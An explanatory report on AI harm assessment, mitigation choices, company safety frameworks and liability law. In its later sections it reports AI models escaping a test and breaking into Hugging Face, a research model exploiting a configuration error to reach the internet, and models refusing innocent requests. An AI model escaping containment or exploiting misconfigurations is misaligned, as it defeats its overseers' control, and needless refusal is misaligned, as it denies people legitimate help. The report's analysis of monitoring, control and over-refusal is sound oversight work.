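Counting harms is useful when there isn't enough money to fix them all. Suppose a city can afford only one of two repairs to its benefits system. One would prevent 50 wrongful stops to payments each year, and the other would prevent 200. A rights-based assessment might rate both problems "high", which gives the city no way to choose. The city can choose by comparing the counts, and the comparison is sound because both measure the same harm in the same unit.

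The case for rights is strongest when a score combines different kinds of effects on different people. Suppose an automated system saves 10,000 applicants ten minutes each but wrongly cuts off one family's income. The applicants save more than 1,600 hours in total, and if each hour is valued highly enough, the system scores as beneficial. Under a rights-based method, the time saved by others cannot offset the family's loss, because the family is entitled to a fair decision.

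Some legal scholars think it is contradictory to measure the value of a fundamental right. Gasiola and colleagues disagree, because regulators cannot impose the same duties on every AI system and so need to tell greater risks from smaller ones, and because courts already compare the seriousness of interferences with different rights. The AI Act also makes such comparisons. It bans emotion recognition in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, so a system's purpose can justify an interference that would otherwise be unacceptable.

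Gasiola and colleagues agree with Mantelero more than their language suggests. Both accept that harms can be ranked by severity, and Gasiola and colleagues also hold that no purpose outweighs harm to the core of a right. They differ over when to consider a system's benefits. In the balancing that Gasiola and colleagues describe, a system's purpose and the cost of regulating it help determine its risk class, while Mantelero's levels describe only the danger to each right. It is better to record the danger first and the justification separately, so that a family that loses its income because of a system can see what the responsible authority knew about the risk and why it went ahead.

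### Do assessors agree with each other?

A severity rating is of little use if it depends mainly on who gave it, and the available measurements of agreement between raters are discouraging. The Farsight raters barely agreed on severity, and they gave one harm a 1, a 3 and a 4. With a likelihood of 3, those ratings would produce scores of 3, 9 and 12 in the matrix above. Under the matrix's example rules, the first rater would accept the harm and the other two would stop the release.

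People also disagree about the severity of incidents that have already happened. Vei and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Paeth, Atherton and others found that curators of the AI Incident Database often give the same incident different severity ratings, partly because the reports are incomplete.

Lack of skill probably adds to the problem. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed developers, deployers and experts, and found that many people who work with high-risk AI do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. Training may help them, but they would still lack facts that nobody has collected, and they would still differ in how much they value privacy.

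An organisation can find out how much its assessors disagree about severity. It can write a concrete example for each level, such as "loses a month's income" for high severity, and have several people rate each harm before they discuss it. If their ratings differ, it should ask why. Two assessors may have imagined different victims, in which case they need to describe the harm more precisely. If they pictured the same victim and still disagree, the organisation should record both ratings, because averaging a 1 and a 4 would give a moderate severity that neither assessor thinks is right.

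## How is it decided what to do about a harm?

Once a team has graded a harm and has some idea of its cause, it has to choose a response. For example, an adult looking for children to contact could reach them through the shared-chat feature of the mathematics tutor for children. The company has at least seven options for responding.

| Response | What the company would do | What could still go wrong |
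|---|---|---|
| Do not build or deploy | Leave shared chat out | Pupils may move to another app with no protection at all |
| Change the design | Let pupils send each other only ready-made hints | An outsider could still pose as a pupil, though without being able to arrange a meeting |
| Limit the use | Open the chat only to classes that a school has registered | Someone could get in with a stolen school account |
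| Warn | Tell pupils not to give personal details to strangers | Some children will ignore the message or forget it |
| Monitor | Look for suspicious messages and block the senders | The alert may come after the adult has made contact |
| Compensate | Pay for counselling and other support after an incident | Money does not undo the abuse |
| Accept the residual risk | Record the remaining danger and release the feature | Children bear a risk that somebody else accepted |

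Most of these can be combined. A company might restrict the chat to registered classes, monitor it, and set money aside for anyone it fails to protect.

### Why removal comes before warning

The table roughly follows the order safety engineers prefer. Workplace safety specialists call a similar ranking the hierarchy of controls. It puts removing a hazard first, then replacing it with something less dangerous, building barriers around it, setting rules and training people, and finally giving them protective equipment.

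Removal comes first because it doesn't depend on how anyone behaves. A warning protects a pupil only if the pupil notices it, understands it, remembers it at the right moment and acts on it. If pupils have a 90% chance of completing each step, independently of the others, the warning protects about 66% of them (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

Warnings also reach only the people who use a system. The Dutch families would not have seen a notice about false fraud alerts on an official's screen. Warnings are inexpensive and leave the product unchanged, so a team in a hurry may choose one for reasons that have little to do with safety.

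The order is a sensible default, but removing a hazard can also remove the benefit. This is a constant problem with general-purpose models, because the same skill at finding software flaws helps people both repair and exploit them. Developers therefore rely heavily on the measures in the middle of the table. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on its models' most dangerous abilities, describes three kinds of protection against malicious users: the model refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to trick it, monitors catch people who get past the refusals, and the company gives access only to trusted people. The options against a model that itself misbehaves include denying it the permissions it would need to do damage, which is much closer to removing the hazard.

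Several protections together can be far stronger than one, but it is easy to overestimate how much stronger. Suppose people make 100 serious attempts to misuse a model, and that refusals alone would stop 90 of them and monitors alone would catch 80. If the monitors catch the same share of the ten attempts that get past refusals, two succeed. But if one disguise gets past both protections, as many as ten could succeed. A team should therefore test the protections together before estimating the remaining risk.

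### Who signs for what remains

Under the Manage function of the NIST framework, the organisation records its residual risk. OpenAI's policy is more explicit about who accepts that risk. Staff write a report listing the ways a release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the residual risk. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the report and can recommend release or ask for more tests or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

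The group assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for this, so the decision depends on the judgement of the people involved. A signature is still useful because it records who knew about the danger and when, but nobody signs on behalf of the hospital or bank that an attacker might later target.

### Anthropic's approach to harms

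Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) describes how the developer of the Claude models chooses its measures for harms ranging from fraud to biological threats. The approach complements the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers only catastrophic risks. Staff consider effects along five dimensions:

- *physical*: bodily health and well-being
- *psychological*: mental health and thinking
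- *economic*: money and property
- *societal*: communities, institutions and shared systems
- *individual autonomy*: personal decisions and freedoms

For each dimension, Anthropic considers seven factors: likelihood, scale, affected populations, duration, causality, the technology's contribution, and the feasibility of mitigation. It does not define or weight them. The technology's contribution presumably means how much the model adds to what people could do without it, which is useful to ask about, say, a phishing email that anyone could write by hand. Feasibility is a more doubtful factor, because a team may be tempted to give a harm low priority if it is hard to reduce, even though that difficulty could be a good reason to withhold the feature.

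Anthropic's measures start with a usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do with its models. The company also tests models before and after launch, partly by attacking them to expose faults, and looks for misuse. When it finds misuse, its responses range from modifying a prompt to blocking the account. These measures fall mostly under limiting and monitoring use in the table above.

Anthropic gives two cases. The first is *computer use*, a model's ability to operate software through the screen as a person would. Staff considered which programs a model might operate and in what settings. Unauthorised automation of banking software could help someone commit fraud, and unauthorised automation of communication tools could help someone send phishing messages or run an influence campaign. Anthropic responded with stricter enforcement thresholds and a monitoring method called hierarchical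 summarisation. A model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, so that staff can look for patterns of abuse without reading everyone's conversations.

The second case is about which requests a model should answer. Training a model to be more helpful can make it more likely to give out dangerous information, while training it too hard to be harmless can make it refuse innocent questions. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic tested requests ranging from innocent to dangerous and trained the model to give safe, helpful answers to ambiguous requests it had previously refused. Unnecessary refusals fell by 45%.

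That figure is relative, and Anthropic does not give the starting rate. The change could be from 100 wrongly refused requests in every 1,000 to 55, or from 10 to between five and six. Anthropic also gives no matching figure for harmful answers, saying only that strong safeguards remained. The case is still valuable because it treats refusals as a possible source of harm. If a carer asks how much of a medicine is dangerous and gets no answer, the mitigation itself may have caused harm.

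Monitoring can also disrupt legitimate work, and the rarer misuse is, the larger the share of alerts that are false. Suppose 100 of every million tasks are misuse, and a monitor catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of legitimate tasks. It will catch 95 cases of misuse and interrupt 9,999 legitimate tasks, so about 99% of its alerts will be wrong. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced safeguards for Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, it warned customers that the safeguards could stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. People using ChatGPT might get a chance to review a flagged action, but if software was connected directly to the model, the task would stop.

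Anthropic described its 2025 approach as still evolving. By August 2026, its public case for its most capable models involved a much longer, 186-page report on safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause work on the models if it followed those safeguards. A few days later, OpenAI paused some of its own work over similar concerns. Both companies had detailed written policies but chose different mitigations.

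### Does a framework compel anyone to act?

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined what OpenAI's policy requires and what it merely permits. They borrowed a method from the study of affordances, meaning the actions that an object makes possible, easy or hard for a particular person. A sign asking drivers to slow down and a locked gate both affect traffic, but a driver can ignore only the sign. The method grades such effects:

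- *Allow*: the person is free to act or not.
- *Encourage* or *discourage*: one choice is easier or harder than another.
- *Request*: there is a call for the action, but the person can get around it.
- *Demand* or *refuse*: the person has no way around it.

The researchers first compared the dangers the policy prioritises with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. They then graded passages of the policy by their effect on three decision-makers: the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee.

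Coggins and colleagues found that the policy requests evaluation of some risks in three subdomains and research into some risks in three more. It merely allows evaluation in the other 18, which include discrimination and privacy, and does not demand any evaluation. The chief executive appoints the advisory group, decides its resources, can reject its advice and can act without it. The researchers concluded that the policy guarantees no mitigation.

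Coggins and colleagues' strongest evidence concerns the chief executive, because it comes from plain wording: the advisory group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The policy's narrow scope is weaker evidence, because OpenAI tests for bias and false statements under other procedures, as they acknowledge. The policy covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

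Two of their other conclusions go further than the text supports. They say the policy encourages OpenAI to release models with "medium" dangerous abilities, because the 2025 version dropped that level. OpenAI said the level had played no part in its decisions, so it seems fairer to say that the policy allows such releases. They also emphasise that the chief executive may release more dangerous models if rivals do. The policy does let OpenAI relax its safeguards when a rival releases a comparable model without them, but OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions, which is a better reason for concern than the clause itself.

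Coggins and colleagues grade the policy as making no demands, partly because it is only a PDF file. The same is true of every company policy, including very strict ones, so readers cannot use this argument to distinguish a strong policy from a weak one. A more useful test is to see what a company does when following its policy becomes expensive.

### The first test of a rule to stop

OpenAI's policy requires it to "halt further development" at the highest level of danger, called Critical, until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Other developers have similar rules. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed commitments to halt development among their shared features.

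On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model still in development. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company slowed development, expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so, and needed stronger safeguards during development and before release.

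Whether OpenAI broke its rule depends partly on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold, and on whether the company had specified the necessary safeguards by then. Under the policy, OpenAI decides both questions. In 2025 it said it expected to update the policy before any of its models became Critical, but it was still rewriting the document in August 2026. Even so, the policy seems to have had some effect. Outsiders could hold OpenAI to a threshold it had published in advance, and the company did slow down.

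OpenAI's other reason for acting was the break-in at Hugging Face by models that had escaped a test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, and put its largest training run on hold. It also required a new kind of monitoring when training its most capable models. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and it adds about 20% to the computing needed. Committing that much computing goes well beyond writing a policy, although OpenAI could still reverse the decision.

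By November, OpenAI had added more checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises the changes:

- A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before they move to the next stage.
- Models train without live internet access, and teams of models try to break out of the closed environment so that staff can find its weaknesses.
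- If a research model reaches the internet, the monitoring system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically.
- A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt a job. It also stops the output of the most capable research models if Control Room itself becomes unavailable.

OpenAI used these powers. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access. It also held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

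In Coggins and colleagues' terms, the safety review is still a request, since the company runs it and can presumably overrule it. The automatic stop is closer to a demand because it takes effect before anyone weighs the downsides of stopping. This is a good reason to build the most important rules into equipment where possible, though staff can usually reconfigure the equipment.

Other commitments are still aspirations. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, proposes that structured safety documents "should be required" before frontier training continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use, but OpenAI calls that standard a "north star" and is still working on the rules.

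Outsiders can also hold a company to its public promises. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the escapes. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If the state wins, ignoring a published safety policy will be riskier, but companies may also write vaguer policies.

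### Deciding not to deploy

Many public bodies could do without a particular AI system altogether, whereas a company that pauses a model normally intends to release it later. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that too many US state leaders accept claims about the benefits of AI at face value and go straight to how to use a system without deciding whether to use it at all. The memo proposes that states adopt a consistent process for making that decision first. It offers several ways to set one up, because states differ in their needs and structures.

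State agencies use AI in decisions about healthcare, housing, education and policing. AI systems can affect tens of millions of low-income Americans through decisions about food assistance, Medicaid and disability payments. Government use of AI has also spread quickly. In a survey cited by the Federation of American Scientists, 59% of state and local government employees reported that their agency had made an AI application available by 2024.

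The order in which a team asks whether to use a system and how to make it safe matters, because answers to the second question tend to assume that the system should be used. A team that has to make a fraud detector safe will compare thresholds, training data and appeal forms, but it has little reason to ask whether a risk score should ever stop a family's payments.

The main objection is that refusing a useful system also harms people. Suppose a state office decides 10,000 disability claims a year. Its staff wrongly reject 400 of them, and claimants wait five months for a decision. A proposed AI system would wrongly reject 300 and cut the wait to two months. If the state refuses the system, the office wrongly denies payments to 100 more people a year, and everyone waits three months longer. These harms are easy to overlook because AI incident databases don't record harm that an AI system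 might have prevented.

OpenAI made a similar argument about Astra in August 2026, saying that models good at hacking should help defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers find them. OpenAI profits from releasing its models. Its argument is still reasonable, but attackers could use the same model, so the benefit to defenders depends largely on who gets access first and how fast defenders can make repairs. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have released some models first to selected partners, which gives those partners a head start but makes other defenders wait.

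The objection shows that refusing the system needs as much justification as buying it, but not that the disability office should buy it. The figure of 300 may come from the vendor's tests on other claimants, so the office could first run the system alongside its staff, without letting it decide anything, and compare the errors. It should also find out who the 300 people are. If most of them have rare illnesses that the system handles badly, the system would be seriously unfair to them even if the total were lower. The office may also have alternatives besides its present process. If a clearer form and ten more caseworkers would also cut the wait to two months, claimants would lose much less if the office refused the AI system.

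Some decisions are also easier to reverse than others. An office that declines a system this year can adopt it next year, but one that has dismissed its caseworkers cannot quickly go back. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for download. This favours waiting when the possible harm is grave and the evidence is limited. But the delay harms claimants who go without money in the meantime, so a refusal should have a review date. The office could write down the error rate and waiting time at which it would reconsider and, if it adopts the system, the figures at which it would switch the system off.

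## Who is responsible for preventing and repairing harm?

Someone has to decide whether to adopt, restrict or switch off an AI system, and several organisations could often do so. In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police stepped down after it emerged that the force had relied on false evidence from an AI system. A week later a member of the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked Google, whose products were not involved, who should be responsible when people rely on something a model has made up.

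In a hypothetical case, a police officer asks an AI assistant to summarise what is known about a taxi driver. The summary includes a made-up conviction for assault, the officer passes it on to the licensing authority, and the driver loses three months' income. One company trained the model and another built the assistant on it. The police force is the deployer and the officer is the user.

| | What they could have known | What they could have changed |
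|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How often the model invents facts about people | Train it to admit when it has no source |
| Product company | That police forces were among its customers | Make the assistant link every claim about a person to a document |
| Police force | That officers used it for background checks | Forbid this use, or require a check against official records |
| Officer | Whether the conviction was in those records | Look it up before passing it on |

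The officer could have prevented this error in a few minutes, but improving the assistant can also reduce such errors. Suppose the force makes 20,000 such checks a year, the assistant invents something damaging in 100 of them, and officers catch 90, so ten false reports get through. Either halving the assistant's errors or training officers to catch 95 out of 100 would cut that to five. The two measures are equally good for this force, but a better model would also protect people wherever else the police use it. Relying on officers, like relying on warnings, requires somebody to pay attention every time.

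The driver could have changed nothing, and may never learn that an AI system was involved.

### Four jobs inside the company

A model developer can employ thousands of people, and a problem can go unaddressed among them as easily as between two companies. For instance, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed an agent on the internet before the break-in at Hugging Face. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI tries to prevent such gaps by having developers specify who is responsible for what.

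Commitment 8 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, covers responsibility. It concerns only "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, and the chapter's lead drafters assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show that they comply with the AI Act in ways other than following the Code. The Code is therefore optional, but the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

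Commitment 8 divides the work into four responsibilities.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or an independent council |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking on them and conducting risk assessments | Another executive, such as a chief risk officer |
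| Assurance | Telling the board whether all of this is adequate | A head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

The Code presumes that a company has met the requirement if it follows the arrangement in the last column, but it allows other arrangements. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simpler version.

The head of research can change the training plan or delay a project, while a chief risk officer can usually only ask for this. That is a practical reason to make the head of research the owner of the risks, even though that person probably wants to release the model.

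The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, explains how to interpret the commitment. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because they need the most clarification. It interprets them using the ordinary meaning of the words, related law and the purpose of the rule, and notes how they reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries. It then turns these findings into priorities and a detailed checklist. Companies also have to describe the allocation in their safety frameworks and give each person responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to forget, but a risk officer who has to request it from the head of research cannot test that person's model independently.

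The arrangement fails if one person holds two responsibilities that are meant to check each other. Suppose a head of product, who owns the risks, also monitors them. The launch is due in March, and a test in February suggests that the safeguards don't work. The head of product now has to weigh the consequences of a delay and judge whether the test was good enough to take seriously. Even an honest person can get this wrong, because people look much harder for flaws in a test when they dislike the result. If a separate executive monitors the risks, the two may still disagree about the test, but the board has a chance to hear about it.

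The Code's model arrangement expressly rules out only this combination, but others cause similar problems. A chief risk officer who conducts the risk assessments and also assures the board that they are sound will probably repeat any mistake in the method when checking their own work. If a chief executive who owns the risks also leads the committee that oversees them, the directors hear about the risks mainly from the person they are supposed to supervise.

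A company that fills all four posts separately could still ignore the warnings, because Commitment 8 gives the monitoring executive no veto over a release. To make this less likely, the Code calls for a "healthy risk culture". Its suggested signs include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities.

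None of this would help the taxi driver much. Weaker models also invent facts, so the risk of a false conviction is hardly limited to the most capable ones.

### When a deployer becomes a developer

The EU AI Act divides duties between companies. Its most detailed rules, which take effect in stages, cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. The developer of such a system must manage its risks, use suitable training data, test its accuracy, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The developer must also write technical documentation and instructions for use, and correct faults.

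The deployer must follow the instructions and assign oversight to trained people with real authority. It must check that any data it feeds in suits the system's purpose, and keep the logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities. Some deployers must also assess the effects on people's rights before they start using the system.

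This split roughly follows what each side knows. The vendor of a hiring tool knows how it trained the model, and the employer knows who applies and what recruiters do with the scores. But the employer still needs clear instructions from the vendor, which relies on employers to report faults so that it can correct them.

A deployer takes on the developer's duties for a high-risk system in three situations:

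- *It rebrands the system.* A recruitment agency puts its own name on a hiring tool that is already on sale. The agency and the vendor may agree in their contract to divide the duties differently.
- *It substantially modifies the system.* An employer retrains the tool on its own staff records in a way that the vendor's original assessment did not foresee, and this affects whether the tool meets the Act's requirements.
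- *It gives a system a new, high-risk purpose.* A company sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants, although the chatbot's maker did not intend that use.

The original developer then stops being the legal provider of that system. It must still give the new provider the necessary information and reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

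The change of purpose is likely to surprise the most people. A personnel manager with a chatbot subscription could easily start using it to rank job applicants without knowing that this has any legal effect. The rule makes sense because nobody else knows about the new use. But it can leave a small firm responsible for documenting a system whose inner workings it has never seen, and one sentence in the terms of use may free the chatbot's maker from having to help. The Act reduces the problem by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models. The lawyer Fabian Teichmann, who has written about how the Act allocates duties for these models, recommends further guidance and technical standards to make the rules workable.

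### How liability moves down the chain

The UK has no equivalent law. After more than a year of hearings and written evidence, the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers. Deployers often have less power and money, and are less able to identify risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to fall on those best able to prevent harm. In its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee adds that the UK laws that could apply to AI do so mainly at deployment, and that regulators have no power to test systems before release.

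Companies pass on liability mainly through contracts. The barrister Louise Hooper told a committee hearing on liability that when one business buys from another, British law leaves them to work out what is reasonable (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). Suppose a charity pays £10,000 a year for a tool that screens grant applications, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fee. If a fault in the tool costs the charity £200,000, the charity bears £190,000 of it. A large bank might negotiate a higher limit, but a charity will probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

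Lawyers expect contracts to remain central to deciding who is liable for harm from AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group, issued *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It covers how existing English law deals with harm that AI causes by accident. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, contract comes first under the statement, and negligence is the main framework where no contract allocates liability.

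A negligence claim would be little help to the taxi driver. According to Pinsent Masons' report on the draft, the law recognises no liability in negligence for economic harm unless the parties have a "special relationship", which usually involves a contract. The driver lost money and has no contract with the model developer or the product company. A data protection claim might work better, but it would probably be against the police force, which is again the deployer.

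Patients are in a stronger position. Mills & Reeve describe the statement's example of an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, using a faulty diagnostic tool. The trust cannot escape liability to the patient by blaming the developer, so the patient has to pursue only one organisation. The trust can ask a court to make the developer contribute, but it has to show that the developer was at fault. This can be difficult when different companies supplied the data, the model and the application. Clyde & Co warn in *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) that it may be much harder to establish who controlled an AI output than who controlled the output in an ordinary software dispute.

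The committee proposes a dedicated AI Bill. It would require every organisation in the supply chain to take care to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, with duties that vary by role and are stricter for graver risks. Systems with a high risk of harming rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. The committee thinks the EU's AI Act could be a useful starting point for these duties, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

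### "We cannot foresee every use"

Developers reply that they do not control, and often cannot foresee, how other people use their models. At the January hearing, Google's Alexandria Walden said it seemed unreasonable to hold a developer responsible when someone bypasses its safeguards and spreads the result. Walden wanted responsibility to depend on the harm and on who was more to blame. Baroness Kennedy, a member of the committee, asked why the people who make the profits should not be responsible, since that would give them a reason to build better products.

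Microsoft and Meta gave evidence a month later, in the hearing published as *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Microsoft's Ginny Badanes said that responsibility should lie with whoever has "meaningful control", and that the company lacks some of the information it would need to anticipate the next risks. Meta's Rob Sherman declined to propose a legal rule, but expected a court to ask who had been best placed to guard against the harm.

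Sherman's test is almost the same as the committee's, so they really disagree about who is responsible under it. The companies have a fair argument about deliberate misuse. A fraudster who uses a model to write convincing emails is more to blame than the developer, and punishing the developer for every such email would make it withdraw useful features. But Badanes accepted that companies should close gaps that make fraud too easy.

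The argument is much weaker when a model gets something wrong. Google and Meta told the committee that their models can produce false information. A developer may not foresee that a police officer will ask about a taxi driver, but it can foresee that some users will ask about real people and believe the answers. It can measure how often those answers are false without knowing who will ask. It can't know whether a particular police force checks the answers, which is a good reason to give the force a duty as well.

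Developers and deployers also each have an interest in how responsibility is divided between them. Norhashim (2026) notes in *Responsibility for AI*, a summary of a discussion in Singapore, that developers may seek to limit their liability for how people use their models and to protect their intellectual property. Deployers want to create new markets while keeping their own responsibility small. If both succeed in limiting their responsibility, the person harmed bears the loss.

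Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the British government made no commitments by the two-month deadline for answering the committee. In February, the AI minister had told the committee that each department looks after ethics and compliance in its own sector, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. It included a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm among the approaches that may be necessary.

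### What an injured person can claim in the EU

Liability law applies after harm occurs, but the prospect of paying damages can also make companies more careful beforehand. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after that date, while older ones stay under the 1985 rules.

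A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless. Suppose software that adjusts insulin doses gives a patient far too much. The patient has no access to the code or the test results, so the directive helps in several ways:

- If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose what it has.
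- If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, once the patient has shown that they are likely.

The company may try to rebut these presumptions. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the whole amount from any of them. The companies can agree by contract which of them ultimately pays, but this cannot reduce what the patient receives. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it becomes liable as its maker.

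The directive also lets a maker escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. It would hardly excuse a language model's tendency to make things up, because that fault is well known.

The directive's main gap is that it covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Lost income, discrimination or a breach of privacy does not count on its own. A taxi driver in France who lost a licence because of an invented conviction could not use the directive, nor could a woman whom a hiring tool rejected unfairly. It also applies only to makers and suppliers of products, so it gives nobody a claim against a public office that merely used one.

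The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled part of this gap. It covered fault-based claims, including discrimination claims where national law allows them. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had led to the AI output that caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A rejected applicant now depends on national rules of evidence, which may help claimants in discrimination cases but help them much less in others.

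Mozilla (2025) has proposed rules close to those that were dropped. Companies along the chain would share liability where a claimant can show fault, and the law would ease the burden of proof and give claimants better access to evidence. This seems a reasonable compromise, because it would spare a developer that took proper care and make it easier for claimants to prove a lack of care when the developer holds the relevant documents, as it usually does.

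### Who gets help with the job

Giving people a duty does little good if they have no practical way to carry it out. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews 226 tools for responsible AI, such as checklists, questionnaires and software, and records which people each tool is for and which stages of a system's life it addresses. Only 82 of the tools came with any evidence that someone had checked whether they were usable or effective, even though the review counted hypothetical case studies as evidence.

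The table shows how many of those 82 tools serve each group, with the nearest equivalent in the taxi case. Many tools serve more than one group.

| Group | In the taxi case | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Engineers who train the model | 64 (78.0%) |
| Designers | Product managers who plan the assistant | 44 (53.7%) |
| Leaders | The chief constable, or a company's chief executive | 15 (18.3%) |
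| End-users | The police officer | 9 (11.0%) |
| Affected communities | The taxi driver | 8 (9.8%) |

The tools are spread just as unevenly across the stages of an AI system's life. About 60% of the checked tools address building the statistical model, but only 23% address deployment and 17% the early question of whether the system is worth having. UK law applies mainly to deployment, so the organisations there with the most legal exposure have few tools made for that stage.

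The number of published tools is only a rough guide to need. Engineers may have 64 tools because researchers like to write them, while a chief constable might need only one good checklist. The review also left out tools written for governments. But the shortage for users and affected people is hard to dismiss, because the few tools they have mostly help once a system is already running. One is a browser extension that shows people who may be targeting them with political advertisements, and another detects whether someone's writing was used to train a model. Among the tools they checked, Kuehnert and colleagues found only one that gives affected communities a say in whether a system is worth building. That tool, Microsoft's Community Jury, is used only if an organisation chooses to convene it.

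## What do governments require before an AI system is used on people?

Most of the procedures described so far are voluntary, so a company or public office can skip them when a deadline is close. A legal duty removes that choice. The law must specify which systems the duty covers, what the organisation has to write down, who receives the result, and what the penalty is for ignoring the duty. A weakness in one of these parts can undermine the others. For example, a city that has to assess its benefits system but doesn't have to show anyone the result can write almost anything.

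### The European Union's two assessments

Whether the EU AI Act applies depends mainly on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of "high-risk" uses, such as exam scoring, CV sorting, and credit scoring that can deny someone a loan. Article 9 of the Act sets out how the developer must manage the risks of such a system, and Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

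Article 9 requires a process that continues for as long as the system is in use:

1. The developer identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
2. It estimates those risks, both for the intended use and for misuse that it can reasonably foresee.
3. It adds any risks that appear in data collected after the system goes on sale.
4. It chooses measures against them. It must first design risks out as far as technically feasible, then control what it cannot remove, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

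The last step follows safety engineers' preference for removing a hazard over warning about it. Before sale, the developer must also test the system against measures and thresholds it has set in advance, and consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

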